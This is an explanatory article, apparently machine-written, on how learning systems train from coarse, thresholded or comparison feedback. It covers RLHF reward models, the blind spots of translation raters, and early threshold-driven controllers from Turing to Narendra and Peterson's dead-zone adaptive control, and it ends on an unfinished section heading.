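# Training from coarse or thresholded human feedback, and whether models exploit what raters cannot perceive

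## Feedback that registers only large changes

Some machine-learning systems learn from judgements of their own output. A person, called the rater, judges an output, such as an answer, a summary or a few seconds of robot movement, and training makes the system more likely to produce outputs like those the rater judged favourably. An instrument or another model can also act as the rater. The policy is the rule that training adjusts, which maps a situation to an action or a request to a text. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of the chatbot ChatGPT.

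Much of this feedback is coarse, meaning that it has few possible values however finely the underlying quality varies. A chatbot user who presses thumbs up gives the same signal for a decent answer as for a superb one. Other raters react only to large changes, not to smaller improvements or lapses. This raises the questions of what a policy can learn from such signals and what happens to the qualities they miss.

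Suppose a rater judges translations into English but cannot read the source language, and the correct translation of a sentence is "This medicine is not suitable for children." The rater may well not notice the mistake in "This medicine is not suitable to children", but will object at once to "Medicine this for children not suitable is". The rater will approve "This medicine is suitable for children", even though it reverses the meaning, because the English is perfect.

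Translation researchers distinguish between fluency, which is how grammatical and natural the output is in its own language, and adequacy, which is how far it preserves the meaning of the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a perfectly fluent translation can omit content or reverse a relation, and someone who reads only the translation may have no way to tell.

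### From a judgement to a trained policy

The simplest arrangement uses the rater's answers directly. The policy produces an output, the rater approves or rejects it, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make approved outputs more probable and rejected ones less probable. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes traditional reinforcement learning this way, as up-weighting responses with good feedback and down-weighting those with bad.

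Robots and game-playing programs have learned in this way for years. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) describe systems in which the human response is the only reward, and others that add it to a reward from the task itself, R′ = R + F, where F is the human's part. In other systems, the person recommends an action, and the advice changes the policy directly instead of through a reward. They also note that a response always arrives after the action and may refer to one moment or to a whole sequence. Coarse feedback makes this problem worse, since a thumbs down on a translated page does not show which sentence the rater disliked.

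Direct training needs a rater for every output, which soon becomes expensive. Standard RLHF therefore uses a reward model, which learns to predict the rater's judgement and then scores outputs in the rater's place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they generate many responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

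The fitting step deserves a closer look, because it is where the rater's limits enter the machinery. In the usual case the rater sees two responses, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log P for the choices raters made. Raters can also label responses one at a time. For what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, each response is labelled y = 1 if correct or y = 0 if incorrect, and the model learns the probability p that y = 1 by minimising −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected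 responses.

The decimals in a reward model's scores can mislead. A model may score two responses 2.31 and 2.47, but it learned the raters' preferences only from answers such as "A" or "B". Some of the precision may be real, since random variation in many coarse answers can carry graded information, and some of it is the model's extrapolation.

RLHF is now one part of post-training, along with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use in domains such as mathematics where answers can be checked. Automatic checks now do some of the work of human raters, but they also commonly label answers right or wrong, so coarse feedback persists.

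### Binary, dead-zone and comparison feedback

Let q stand for a quality of the output, say fluency on a scale from 0 to 10. Binary feedback reports whether q clears a bar τ:

b = 1 if q > τ, and b = 0 otherwise

Binary feedback registers a change in quality only when the change crosses the approval threshold. If the threshold is 6, translations at 6.5 and 9.5 receive the same approval, so a policy that already writes at 6.5 gets no extra reward for improving. But an edit that lifts a sentence from 5.9 to 6.1 turns a rejection into an approval.

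Dead-zone feedback responds to a change, Δq, and only if the change is big enough:

z = 0 if |Δq| < d, and z = the sign of Δq otherwise

The range of changes smaller than d is called the dead zone. If d is 1, the edit from 5.9 to 6.1 now gets no response, and neither does one from 8.9 to 9.1, while a rewrite that moves the sentence from 7 to 9 gets +1 even though there is no bar between those scores. Some versions return the size of the change instead of its sign. Δq may also be an error, the distance between the output and some target, in which case the learner gets no feedback while that distance is less than d.

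Comparison feedback reports which of two outputs is better:

c = 1 if q(A) > q(B), and c = 0 if q(B) > q(A)

A comparison has no fixed threshold, so it can in principle separate a translation rated 9.1 from one rated 9.3, but it doesn't show whether either is good. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls feedback on a single output absolute and feedback on several outputs relative, and it allows a relative judgement to rate outputs as equal. If raters have only two buttons and no "no difference" option, they have to guess when they see no difference.

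Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, offers a way to measure how close two translations can be before a person starts guessing. The just noticeable difference is the size of change that a person detects at a stated rate, often 50% or 75% of the time. The rate must be stated because detection varies, and the same reader will catch "suitable to" on one occasion and miss it on another. The sharp step at d in the formula therefore simplifies a gradual slope. When a person must choose between two options, guessing succeeds half the time, so 75% is the more natural threshold. In a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the rater well, a difference detected at that rate corresponds to a score gap of log 3, the 1.1 from above.

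The just noticeable difference in weight or brightness is roughly a fixed proportion of the starting level over a wide range. There is no obvious reason to expect the same for fluency.

### Where the threshold sits

A small change in a policy's behavior may not affect its training because the rater doesn't perceive it, the answer format doesn't record it, or the learner's update rule ignores it. Metz and colleagues group the properties of feedback in much the same way, by human, interface and model.

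When the threshold is in perception, the rater doesn't notice that "suitable to" is off. When it is in the answer form, the rater notices the wrong preposition but still gives a thumbs up, because the form has only two buttons and the sentence is good enough. Commercial chat systems, as Metz and colleagues observe, often limit users to a thumbs up or down or a choice between two responses, where a rating scale or slider would convey more information.

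It is hard to measure how much a coarse rating scale alone hurts training when the raters are human, because their perception is also coarse. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) avoided this problem by simulating the ratings. It trained a translation system on BLEU, an automatic score for overlap with a human translation, rounded into between two and eleven bins. With six or more bins, the system improved as much as it did with the continuous score, in both language pairs. With fewer than six, the gains shrank steadily as the number of bins fell. However, the simulation is a generous model of a human rater because it leaves out fatigue and hesitation.

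Interpreting a rater's feedback before the update can also introduce a threshold that the rater doesn't know about. Metz and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies a spoken or written remark as −1, 0 or +1. Faint praise may come out as 0. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on users' reactions in ordinary conversations, uses a graded scale with a neutral or unclear middle, where "Okay, next question" is placed. A follow-up message counts as positive engagement only if it shows clear positive emotion and builds on the answer. For unclear messages, the labelling instructions allow the labeller to consider the answer itself and raise or lower its rating based on quality. This separates some answers that would otherwise stay in the middle, but the distinctions reflect the labeller's judgment rather than the user's.

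The learner can also ignore small errors by design, or overreact to coarse feedback. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi mention algorithms that rule out an action in a given situation after a single "bad".

It is useful to distinguish these causes because they have different remedies. One test is to give the same rater a slider instead of buttons. If the rater now gives "to" and "for" different marks, the buttons were too coarse. If the marks stay equal, the rater probably can't perceive the difference, or is bored. Finding a threshold in the update rule requires only access to the code, not an experiment on raters. The cause is hardest to identify when the data contain a neutral label. Process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, typically learn from labels of −1, 0 and +1. A 0 from a human labeller might mean that the step does no harm, that it does very little good, or that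 the labeller could not tell.

### Dead zones and blind spots

The failures described so far involve changes too small for the rater's answer to register. The missing "not" in the medicine example is a different kind of failure, because the error is about as large as a short sentence can contain and the answer still does not change. A rater has a blind spot for a quality if no change in that quality, within the range that matters, affects the answer. If g(f, a) is the rater's response to a translation with fluency f and adequacy a, a blind spot for adequacy means that g(f, a) = g(f, a′) for every pair of values a and a′. A dead zone in fluency means only that g does not change when f changes by less than d.

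Small flaws can add up to something a rater notices. A rater will notice ten slightly clumsy phrases on a page, at least when comparing it with the original version, but could miss the whole decline when comparing each draft only with the one before. Mistranslations don't become noticeable in this way, because a rater who can't read the source language will miss ten as easily as one.

Dead zones and blind spots also affect a reward model differently. If a share p of raters prefers translation A to translation B, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the score gap equals log(p / (1 − p)). If A and B are equally fluent and differ only in adequacy, raters who cannot read the source will split evenly, so p is one half, the gap is zero, and the training data gives no signal to score the mistranslation lower. A tiny difference in fluency, which falls in a dead zone, also yields a nearly even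 split. But the same raters have judged pairs with large differences in fluency, and a reward model fitted to those may extend the pattern down to differences that no rater noticed. It cannot do this for a blind spot, because raters do not detect large differences there either.

The argument holds fluency fixed, but real errors in meaning sometimes reduce fluency too. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) cites earlier work in which fluency and adequacy scores were highly correlated. If mistranslations tend to come in garbled English, a rater who judges only fluency will penalise some of them by accident. This works less well if the system's mistranslations become fluent. Whether training pushes a policy to exploit the gap between fluency and adequacy is a separate question.

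Martindale and Carpuat's own pilot study suggests that readers do react as the example supposes. They showed people a series of machine translations and asked how much they trusted the system. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 among the 32 people who saw a disfluent translation after three good ones. It fell by only 0.21 among the 28 who saw a fluent but misleading one, not significantly more than in the control group. Trust in the misleading translation did not drop even after readers had seen a human version, but the study did not check whether they had understood it. The study used only one example of each error, so it is only weak evidence.

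A larger study, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), asked 452 museum visitors to rate translations from Spanish as correct, unclear or problematic, with the Spanish sentence in view. In one example, a message about having stepped on letters and signs in many languages became "Write letters and signs of many languages." The 36 visitors with high proficiency in Spanish noticed errors of every kind. The 353 with some Spanish noticed disfluent translations but missed inadequate ones, even though they could see the source and had some ability to read it. The 63 with no Spanish missed both, although English speakers had spotted the fluency errors when the researchers tested the material. That last group was small, so the lack of a statistical difference does not prove that they noticed nothing. The errors were also constructed for a short, low-stakes game.

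An automatic rater may also make little use of some of the information it receives. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, a prominent metric that scores a translation using the source and a human reference. When they paired good German–English translations with unrelated source sentences, the average score fell only from 0.890 to 0.846. Replacing the reference instead lowered it to 0.428. COMET's score is therefore weakly sensitive to the source, but not blind to it. If a binary threshold approved anything above 0.8, however, the average German–English translation would pass even when paired with an unrelated source.

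## Early machines that learned from a threshold signal

Four machines designed between 1948 and 1973 learned from coarse signals. Only Alan Turing's had a human rater; in the others, the signal came from an instrument or the result of a card game. They are therefore evidence that a machine can learn from coarse feedback, but they don't show how human perception limits what it learns. They are simple enough for a reader to follow every step from the signal to the resulting change in the machine, and in one case to calculate exactly how much is lost by using a threshold.

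### Turing's pleasure and pain inputs

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing proposed educating a machine by reward and punishment, much as a teacher educates a child. The machine, which he called P-type, works from a table. The table should give an action and the next situation for every situation the machine can be in, but much of it starts blank. When the machine reaches a blank, it picks an entry at random, writes it in as tentative and acts on it.

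The teacher has two signals. Pain cancels every tentative entry, and pleasure makes every tentative entry permanent. If the teacher gives neither, the machine keeps using the tentative entries. Turing intended pain for wrong behaviour and pleasure for particularly right behaviour, so anything in between would get no signal.

Because each signal applies to all the tentative entries at once, the speed of learning depends heavily on how often the teacher gives one. Suppose ten entries are blank and each has two possible fillings, one of them right. If the teacher waits until the machine has filled all ten, and gives pleasure only when all are right, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and every failure erases the right entries along with the wrong ones. If the teacher judges each entry as it appears, the machine needs two tries per entry on average, or about 20 in all. But judging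 each entry requires the teacher to know the right action at every step, while judging all ten together only requires recognising a good result.

Turing tried the scheme by working through a machine on paper. He turned it into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given suitable instructions, but found the method a little disappointing. He first ran the machine under continuous pain, which kept the blank entries from settling, and watched it for some thousands of steps until he could work out which situation it was in at any moment. A teacher who only reacted to good and bad behaviour would have had far less information. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing added that a teacher with no other means of communication can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He also wanted the machine to take instructions in some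 language.

### Peak-holding control

Turing's teacher knew what the machine was supposed to do, but the American engineers Charles Stark Draper and Yao T. Li wanted a controller for cases where nobody knows the right setting in advance. Their main example in Draper and Li (1953), *Control System*, a patent they filed in 1950, is an engine that receives fuel at a constant rate. The ratio of air to fuel that gives the most torque shifts with conditions such as altitude, so a controller that holds the throttle at a fixed setting would not keep torque at its maximum.

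Engineers now call this kind of control extremum seeking. In *Extremum Seeking From 1922 To 2010*, Tan, Moase and colleagues trace it to Leblanc's 1922 proposal for keeping a tram drawing the maximum power from an overhead line. They think Draper and Li's 1951 paper on ignition timing was probably the first in English to describe such an algorithm and its performance.

Draper and Li judged one of the patent's three designs, which they called peak holding, the most satisfactory for noisy systems, but they gave no measurements to support this. A dynamometer on the engine shaft turns torque into a voltage, and a motor moves the throttle steadily in one direction. While torque rises, a capacitor charges to match the voltage. A diode keeps it from discharging, so it holds the highest reading so far. Once the throttle passes the best position, torque begins to fall. When the current reading drops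 a set amount below the held one, a gas-filled tube fires, the motor reverses, and the circuit resets the held value to the current reading. The throttle then passes back over the peak, and the cycle repeats on the other side.

The dynamometer and its tube act as the rater, and they send the motor only a command to reverse. Calling this learning is a stretch, since the controller stores only a direction and the last peak. Still, it finds the best setting without a model of the engine and tracks that setting when it changes.

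The controller has a dead zone because it doesn't respond to falls smaller than the set size. But it measures each fall from the held peak, which stays fixed as the torque sinks, so small falls add up until the controller responds. Another of the patent's designs averages the torque over short periods and reverses the motor if the average drops by enough from one period to the next. On a long, gentle slope, each drop could stay under that threshold while the torque kept sinking, as with the reader who compares each draft only with the one before.

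#### What the threshold costs

Let x be the distance of the throttle from its best position, and suppose that the output falls short of its maximum by kx², where k measures how sharp the peak is. Let c be the fall that triggers a reversal. In the ideal case, the engine responds instantly and the instrument has no noise. Each time the throttle passes through x = 0, the capacitor stores the maximum output. The motor then carries the throttle on to some distance a, where the loss has grown to c:

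ka² = c, and so a = √(c/k)

After that the throttle swings back and forth between −a and a. Since it moves at constant speed, it spends equal time at every position in the range, and the average loss is the average of kx² over that range:

average loss = (1/2a) ∫ kx² dx, from −a to a, = ka²/3 = c/3

With k = 1 and c = 0.09, the throttle swings 0.3 either side of the best position and the average loss is 0.03.

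The average loss is c/3 regardless of the sharpness k. If the peak is flatter, the throttle swings further before the output falls by c, but the average loss is the same. An engineer can therefore choose c without knowing k, provided the curve is roughly a parabola near the top.

According to the formula, reducing c from 0.09 to 0.01 cuts the average loss to about 0.003, though the motor reverses three times as often. But a c this small works badly when the readings are noisy. Suppose they vary by up to 0.02 either side of the true output. The capacitor holds the highest reading, so a later one can be 0.04 lower even if the throttle hasn't moved. With c = 0.01 the controller would keep reversing at random, and when it started far from the peak it would often turn back partway through the climb. With c = 0.09 noise alone cannot trigger a reversal. If the held reading is 0.02 too high, the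 motor reverses after a true fall of between 0.05 and 0.09, when the throttle is between 0.22 and 0.3 from the best position. The turning point varies, but the throttle still goes back and forth over the peak.

Draper and Li therefore set the threshold above any noise they expected. They also wanted the search to be slower than the rapid fluctuations of torque within each engine revolution, but faster than drift such as that caused by a change of altitude. Later adaptive controllers put a dead zone into the learning rule for a similar reason.

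Delay increases the loss further. Tsien and Serdengecti (1955), in *Analysis of peak-holding optimalizing control*, added a gradual lag at the input and another at the output, and drew charts from which a designer could read the required drive speed and the resulting loss. A plain delay is enough to show the effect. If the throttle in the example moves 0.1 per second and the instrument reports torque one second late, the throttle has reached 0.4 by the time the reported torque has fallen by 0.09, and the average loss rises from 0.03 to about 0.053. If the delay is a second and a half, the reported torque falls by more than another 0.09 after the motor has turned back, because the readings still reflect the old direction. The controller responds as if the new direction had caused the fall, so it reverses again and drives the throttle away from the peak, even though nothing is wrong with the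 threshold or the instrument.

The remaining design in the patent deals with noise by averaging instead of using a threshold. It moves the throttle slightly back and forth in a sine wave and multiplies the resulting changes in torque by the same wave. Averaged over time, the product is positive when the throttle is below its best setting and negative when it is above, so its sign gives the direction to move. The noise must not be correlated with the test wave, or the controller may move the throttle the wrong way. In a simplified version that Tan and colleagues analyse, the setting drifts, on average, in proportion to the slope of the curve, with an error that shrinks as the test wave gets smaller. Most extremum-seeking systems before 1990 relied on periodic test signals of this sort. Engineers used these methods for decades based on experience, and the first rigorous study of the stability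 of a classic scheme appeared only in 2000.

#### What torque leaves out

Besides maximum torque, the engine's owner cared about avoiding misfiring and detonation, which too much air or too early a spark can cause. Draper and Li noted that both could happen within the normal range of the search, before torque had fallen far enough to reverse the motor. They added a detector for each that forced an immediate reversal.

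This is an early example of a problem with any rater, coarse or fine. Torque might well change a little when an engine starts to detonate, but the controller would not have responded in time, and no choice of c would have made torque a measure of engine damage. The engineers knew which faults to expect and could build a separate instrument for each.

### Barron's reward-punish controller

A peak-holding controller never settles, because it finds the peak by repeatedly overshooting it. Roger Barron designed another trial-and-error controller, which takes random steps biased towards whichever direction has recently worked well. According to his patent, *Self-organizing Control* (Barron, 1972), the randomness prevents the regular oscillation that such controllers otherwise tend to produce. The patent grew out of applications he made in 1966, and he intended the controller for aircraft and spacecraft,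 among other things.

The rater is an electronic circuit. It starts from the error e, the difference between what the pilot commands and what a sensor measures. From the error and its rate of change ė, it predicts the error a short time T ahead by extending the current trend in a straight line:

eₚ = e + Tė

It then looks at whether the predicted error is accelerating towards zero or away from it. With sgn for the sign of a quantity and two dots for acceleration, the verdict is

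V = −sgn(eₚ) × sgn(ëₚ)

A value of +1 means reward and −1 means punish. Suppose an aircraft's nose is 2 degrees too high and coming down at 1 degree per second. With T set to one second, the predicted error is 1 degree, and the circuit rewards downward acceleration. When the nose is only half a degree too high and coming down at the same rate, the predicted error is minus half a degree. The circuit now rewards upward acceleration, so the controller begins to slow the nose before it reaches the right angle.

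The verdict depends only on signs, so a predicted error of 10 degrees gets the same reward or punishment as an error of 1 degree. Barron considered a third value, zero, for moments that called for neither reward nor punishment, but found in practice that two values were enough.

What the verdict changes is a probability. The control signal moves up or down one step at a time, and a counter that runs from 1 to 7 sets the chance that the next step is upward. At 4 the chance is 50%, at 7 about 95%, and at 1 about 5%, with roughly even spacing in between. After each verdict the controller checks which way it had moved and adjusts the counter:

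| Verdict | Direction of the step | Change to the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Up | +1 |
| Punish | Down | +1 |
| Reward | Down | −1 |
| Punish | Up | −1 |

A noise generator then produces a random voltage, a comparator checks it against a level that depends on the counter, and the result determines the next step. Three rewarded upward steps in a row take the counter from 4 to 7. The counter cannot go higher, so a few punishments are always enough to bring it back to the middle.

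Barron also allowed for delay. The controller stores the directions of its last four steps, and the engineer sets a switch to select which step each verdict applies to. If the delay is known and fairly constant, this avoids the problem that makes a slow peak-holding controller turn the wrong way.

When most verdicts are correct, the counter lets the controller step in the right direction more often than the verdicts are correct. If up is the right direction and the circuit's verdicts are correct 70% of the time, with independent errors, a controller that followed only the latest verdict would step the right way 70% of the time. In Barron's design, a correct verdict always raises the counter, whichever way the last step went, and a wrong one always lowers it. The counter is therefore usually near the top, at 7 for about 57% of steps and at 6 for about 25%. Averaged over all seven positions,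 the chance of a step in the right direction is about 84%. By the same arithmetic, a circuit that was wrong 70% of the time would send the controller the wrong way on about 84% of steps. The counter therefore reduces the effect of random errors but makes a consistent error worse.

Barron described a second version of the rater with a similar trade-off. The original measures the acceleration of the error, which requires differentiating a noisy signal twice and so magnifies the noise. The second version replaces that acceleration with the sign of the control signal itself, slightly extrapolated. The circuit is simpler and much less sensitive to noise, but the engineer has to assume which way the aircraft responds to the controls. The original can discover this by experiment because it rates actions by their results. The second version rates actions by whether they should work under the engineer's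 assumption, so if that assumption is wrong, it will reward the steps that increase the error.

A single verdict can also train several controls at once. Each control has its own counter and compares the shared verdict with its own last step. If the rudder moved well and the elevator badly, both may get a reward on that occasion, and the design relies on many trials to separate them. To issue a shared verdict, the rater has to combine all the errors into one measure. The patent suggests a weighted sum of their sizes, with weights chosen by the engineer. The rater cannot respond to errors in a variable that no sensor measures or that has a weight of zero.

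The patent mostly describes circuits. For an application, Barron pointed to a 1966 paper of his that investigated using the method to control the pitch rate and vertical acceleration of a high-performance aircraft.

### Widrow's learning with a critic

Barron's controller received a verdict on every step, but in a card game the verdict comes only when the hand is over. *Punish/Reward* (Widrow, Gupta and Maitra, 1973) used blackjack to show that a machine could learn from wins and losses alone. The learner was an adaptive threshold element, a forerunner of the units in today's neural networks. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and makes one decision if s is positive and the other if s is negative. For blackjack, the inputs would describe the cards in view, and the decision would be whether to take another card.

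The usual way to train such an element is to show it the correct decision and adjust the weights towards it. Widrow and colleagues had no correct decisions to show, so after a win they adjusted the weights as if every decision in the hand had been correct, and after a loss as if the opposite of every decision had been correct. They called this learning with a critic, because a critic judges a performance without showing how to improve it.

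The rule is easy to write down if the weights change by the least-mean-squares method, a standard one for such elements. Let x be the inputs, w the weights, y the decision (+1 or −1) and μ a small number that sets the speed of learning:

w ← w + μ(d − s)x, where d = y after a win and d = −y after a loss

If the score is 0.4, the decision is +1. The rule then pulls the score towards 1 after a win, which is 0.6 away, or towards −1 after a loss, which is 1.4 away. A loss therefore changes the weights more than a win does, and the difference grows as the score approaches 1.

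The element started with no information about blackjack or its objective, and ended up playing nearly as well as what Widrow and colleagues called the Thorp optimal strategy. The strategy is named after the mathematician Edward Thorp, whose *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One* settled a long-standing question by showing that a blackjack player can have a marked advantage. Widrow and colleagues also built a general mathematical model of learning with a critic, which predicted the speed of learning well even though its assumptions did not fit blackjack perfectly.

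The rule punishes every decision in a losing hand, even if the player made them all correctly and lost to a lucky dealer. The method still works because good decisions turn up in winning hands more often than bad ones do, so the undeserved rewards and punishments partly cancel over many hands.

#### When every choice usually loses

When one recurring situation is taken by itself and a decision wins a share p of the time, the pulls towards 1 and −1 balance when the size of the score is 2p − 1. If the decision wins 60% of the time, the score settles 0.2 from zero, on that decision's side, and the element keeps making the same decision.

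With a bad hand, neither choice wins 60% of the time. Suppose taking a card wins 40% of the time and stopping wins 30%. Taking a card is better, but it loses more often than it wins, so on average the rule pushes the score towards stopping. Stopping loses even more often, so the rule pushes the score back towards taking a card, on average twice as hard. The score hovers around zero. If the learning steps are small, the element takes a card only about two-thirds of the time, although it should always take one.

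This happens because of where the threshold is set. Winning more than half the time is a sensible standard for a whole game between equals, but here even the best available play fails it. A critic could avoid this by comparing each result with the result a player could normally expect from that hand, but someone would have to supply those expected results.

Gaines and Quarmby had met the same difficulty in control engineering a few years earlier. Widrow had proposed his method in 1966 under the name bootstrapping. In *The convergence of adaptive pattern classifiers in control systems*, Gaines and Quarmby (1968) pointed out that a game has a definite winner, but a controller may have only its average error over some period to learn from, and nobody knows how small that error could be. If the engineer picks a fixed standard, the controller is likely to receive almost nothing but punishment,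 or almost nothing but reward, at the start, and so learns little.

They also noted that to reward or punish every decision afterward, the machine must store every input and decision until the verdict arrives, which was a burden for the simple hardware of the time. They proposed using three copies of the threshold element. One makes the decisions, while a second is rewarded for each decision as it happens and a third is punished for it. When the verdict arrives, the machine copies the weights of the rewarded or the punished element into the one that decides, so it never needs to store the individual decisions.

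Gaines and Quarmby had no standard to judge a controller against, so they let two identical controllers compete. Each steered a simulated boat across a river 1,000 feet wide, between landing places directly opposite each other, and chose a new angle every 125 feet. The boats travelled at 5 feet per second and the river flowed at 1 foot per second. After each race, the faster controller received a reward for all its decisions and the slower one received a punishment for all its decisions, so one comparison provided the feedback for about eight decisions by each controller.

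Both controllers began with the same structure and settings, but the results varied from run to run. In one run, a boat came close to the best possible crossing while its rival got worse. In another, both boats settled on fairly poor routes. Gaines and Quarmby concluded that this kind of competition was neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable. Competition removes the need for a fixed standard, but the winner of a slow race gets the same reward as the winner of a fast one.

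## Dead zones built into the learner on purpose

Draper and Li set the threshold of their peak-holding controller above the noise so that the motor would not reverse at random. Around 1980, control engineers added a dead zone to the learning rule of a different kind of controller, which measured its error finely and could have responded to even small errors. They had found that when a controller keeps learning from small errors, its settings can keep getting worse while its measured performance improves.

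### Model-reference adaptive control

An autopilot tuned for high altitude may respond too strongly near the ground. Model-reference adaptive control lets the controller retune itself in flight. The engineer writes a reference model, a set of equations for how the aircraft should respond to commands, and the controller computes the model's output as the aircraft flies. Engineers call the controlled system, here the aircraft, the plant. The output error is the plant's measured output minus the model's. A learning rule uses this error to adjust the controller's parameters, such as how strongly it corrects a deviation, until the plant behaves like the model.

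Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, distinguish this output error, which the controller can measure, from the parameter error, which is the distance between the current parameters and the ones that would make the plant match the model. The controller cannot measure the parameter error because the matching parameters are unknown.

As Narendra (1982) recounts in *Application of Adaptive Techniques to Problems in Control and Communication*, several groups proved in 1979 that such controllers are stable, solving a problem that had been open for two decades. With no disturbance, the output error goes to zero. But real plants are subject to gusts of wind and faulty sensors, which the proofs did not cover.

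### How parameters drift

A system with one unknown parameter is enough to show what goes wrong. The example here is a simple case of one that Sanei and French (2004) analyse in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*. Let x be a deviation that the controller should hold at zero, u the control and d a disturbance:

dx/dt = θx + u + d

The controller doesn't know θ, so it uses an estimate θ̂ and adjusts it as it goes:

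u = −ax − θ̂x, and dθ̂/dt = x²

The estimate rises whenever x is not zero. Without a disturbance this makes sense, because a lasting deviation would mean the controller was pushing back too weakly.

Suppose that a = 1, θ = 2, the disturbance d is a constant 1, and the estimate starts at the correct value, 2. The disturbance pushes x up towards 1. The learning rule then raises the estimate, as it would if the estimate were too low. This makes the controller push back harder, and x shrinks to about d/(a + θ̂ − θ). Because x never reaches zero, the estimate keeps rising. After 1,000 seconds, x is about 0.07 and the estimate is about 15.4. After a million seconds, they are about 0.007 and 145.

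Engineers call this parameter drift. It makes the controller fragile, although someone who watched only x would conclude that the controller was still improving. With the right estimate, the system stays stable even if readings of x reach the controller up to about 0.38 seconds late. After 1,000 seconds of drift, a delay of 0.09 seconds is enough to produce growing oscillations. The drifted controller also reacts more sharply when the disturbance changes. If the disturbance switches from 1 to −1, the controller changes its output more than five times as fast as one with the right estimate would. Sanei and French use such a switch to prove that the worst case has no limit, because the longer the drift has gone on, the more violent the reaction can be.

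Some systems stay quiet for a long time and then swing violently, which engineers call bursting. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) describes how this can happen in a wide class of estimation algorithms when the signals they learn from vary too little.

### Learning only from errors that the disturbance cannot explain

In the example, a deviation of 1 could come entirely from the disturbance, so it is no evidence that the estimate is wrong. Narendra and Peterson (1981) built a learning rule on this idea in *Bounded Error Adaptive Control Part II*, and published it in a journal the following year. They wrote the error as a sum of two parts:

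ε = φᵀζ + v

Here φ is the list of parameter errors and ζ the list of signals they multiply, which the controller computes from the plant's input and output. The product φᵀζ is the part of the error that wrong parameters cause, and v is the part that the disturbance causes. (Strictly, ε is the output error plus a correction for recent parameter changes whose effect has not yet reached the output.) The engineer must know a bound v₀ that v never exceeds in size, and adds a small margin δ. The rule for the parameters θ is then

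dθ/dt = −εζ / (1 + ζᵀζ) if |ε| > v₀ + δ, and dθ/dt = 0 otherwise

Suppose v₀ = 4 and δ = 1. An error of 2 might consist of −1 from the parameters and 3 from the disturbance. The controller measures only the total, so a correction based on it would push the parameters the wrong way. If the error is 6, at most 4 comes from the disturbance, so at least 2 comes from the parameters, with the same sign as the total. The parameters as a whole therefore move closer to the right ones whenever adaptation is on, although a single parameter may move away.

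The same reasoning limits how long adaptation can last. Outside the dead zone the parameters contribute more than δ to an error larger than v₀ + δ. If the length of the signal list ζ never exceeds A, half the squared parameter error falls at a rate of at least δ(v₀ + δ)/(1 + A²). It can't fall below zero, so

total adaptation time ≤ ‖φ(0)‖²(1 + A²) / (2δ(v₀ + δ))

where ‖φ(0)‖ is the size of the initial parameter error. If that size is 10 and A is 3, adaptation lasts at most 100 seconds in total, though it may switch on and off many times along the way. With δ = 0.1 the limit rises to about 1,220 seconds. The calculation assumes that the signals stay bounded, and Narendra and Peterson needed a longer argument to show that they do.

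The parameters stop changing when the error stays inside the dead zone, whether or not they are right. In the one-parameter example, the dead zone that Sanei and French prescribe is d/a, or 1. Starting from zero, x approaches 1 from below, so adaptation never begins and the estimate keeps its correct value of 2. An estimate that started somewhat too high would have stayed there too. The deviation remains near 1 permanently, while the drifting controller had reduced it to 0.07.

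Learning algorithms that ignore errors within a tolerance existed before Narendra and Peterson's work. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe learning algorithms with a dead zone that Vladimir Yakubovich published in 1965 and 1966. He expressed the goal as a set of inequalities, and his algorithms could satisfy all of them after a finite number of corrections.

### The simulations

Narendra and Peterson tested the rule on a simulated plant that is unstable when left alone, like a stick balanced on its end. The controller had three adjustable parameters, and the disturbance was the sine wave 4 sin t, added to the plant's output. Even with the right parameters, the disturbance would make the measured error swing by 4.87 either way, so v₀ was 4.87.

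They ran the system with and without a reference input, the command that the plant and the model are supposed to follow:

| Reference input | Dead zone | Parameters | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Error grows without bound | Goes to zero |
| Varied | None | Bounded | Bounded |
| None | 2 | Constant after a finite time | Smaller than with 5 |
| None | 5 | Constant after a finite time | Larger than with 2 |

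The run with no input and no dead zone had the best output error in the table but the worst parameters, so a small observed error does not show that the parameters are right.

The output error is all the controller has to learn from, but it doesn't show whether the plant is doing what it should, because it compares the model with the measured output, not the true one. *Bounded error adaptive control* (Peterson and Narendra, 1982) describes the disturbance as corrupting the measurement of the output. If so, when the measured output settled at zero, the true output must have been swinging by 4 in the opposite direction to the false signal. By the same equations, even the right parameters would have left the true output swinging by about 6.8, because the controller would still have had to balance the plant using a faulty reading.

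Both dead zones stopped the drift, but the proof covers only the larger one, since 2 is well below 4.87. Narendra and Peterson remark that bounds calculated this way tend to be too conservative. A dead zone of 2 may have been enough here because the drift itself was reducing the output error, so the error would eventually fall inside any dead zone. With a smaller dead zone, the parameters drift further before that happens.

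### Why varied inputs help

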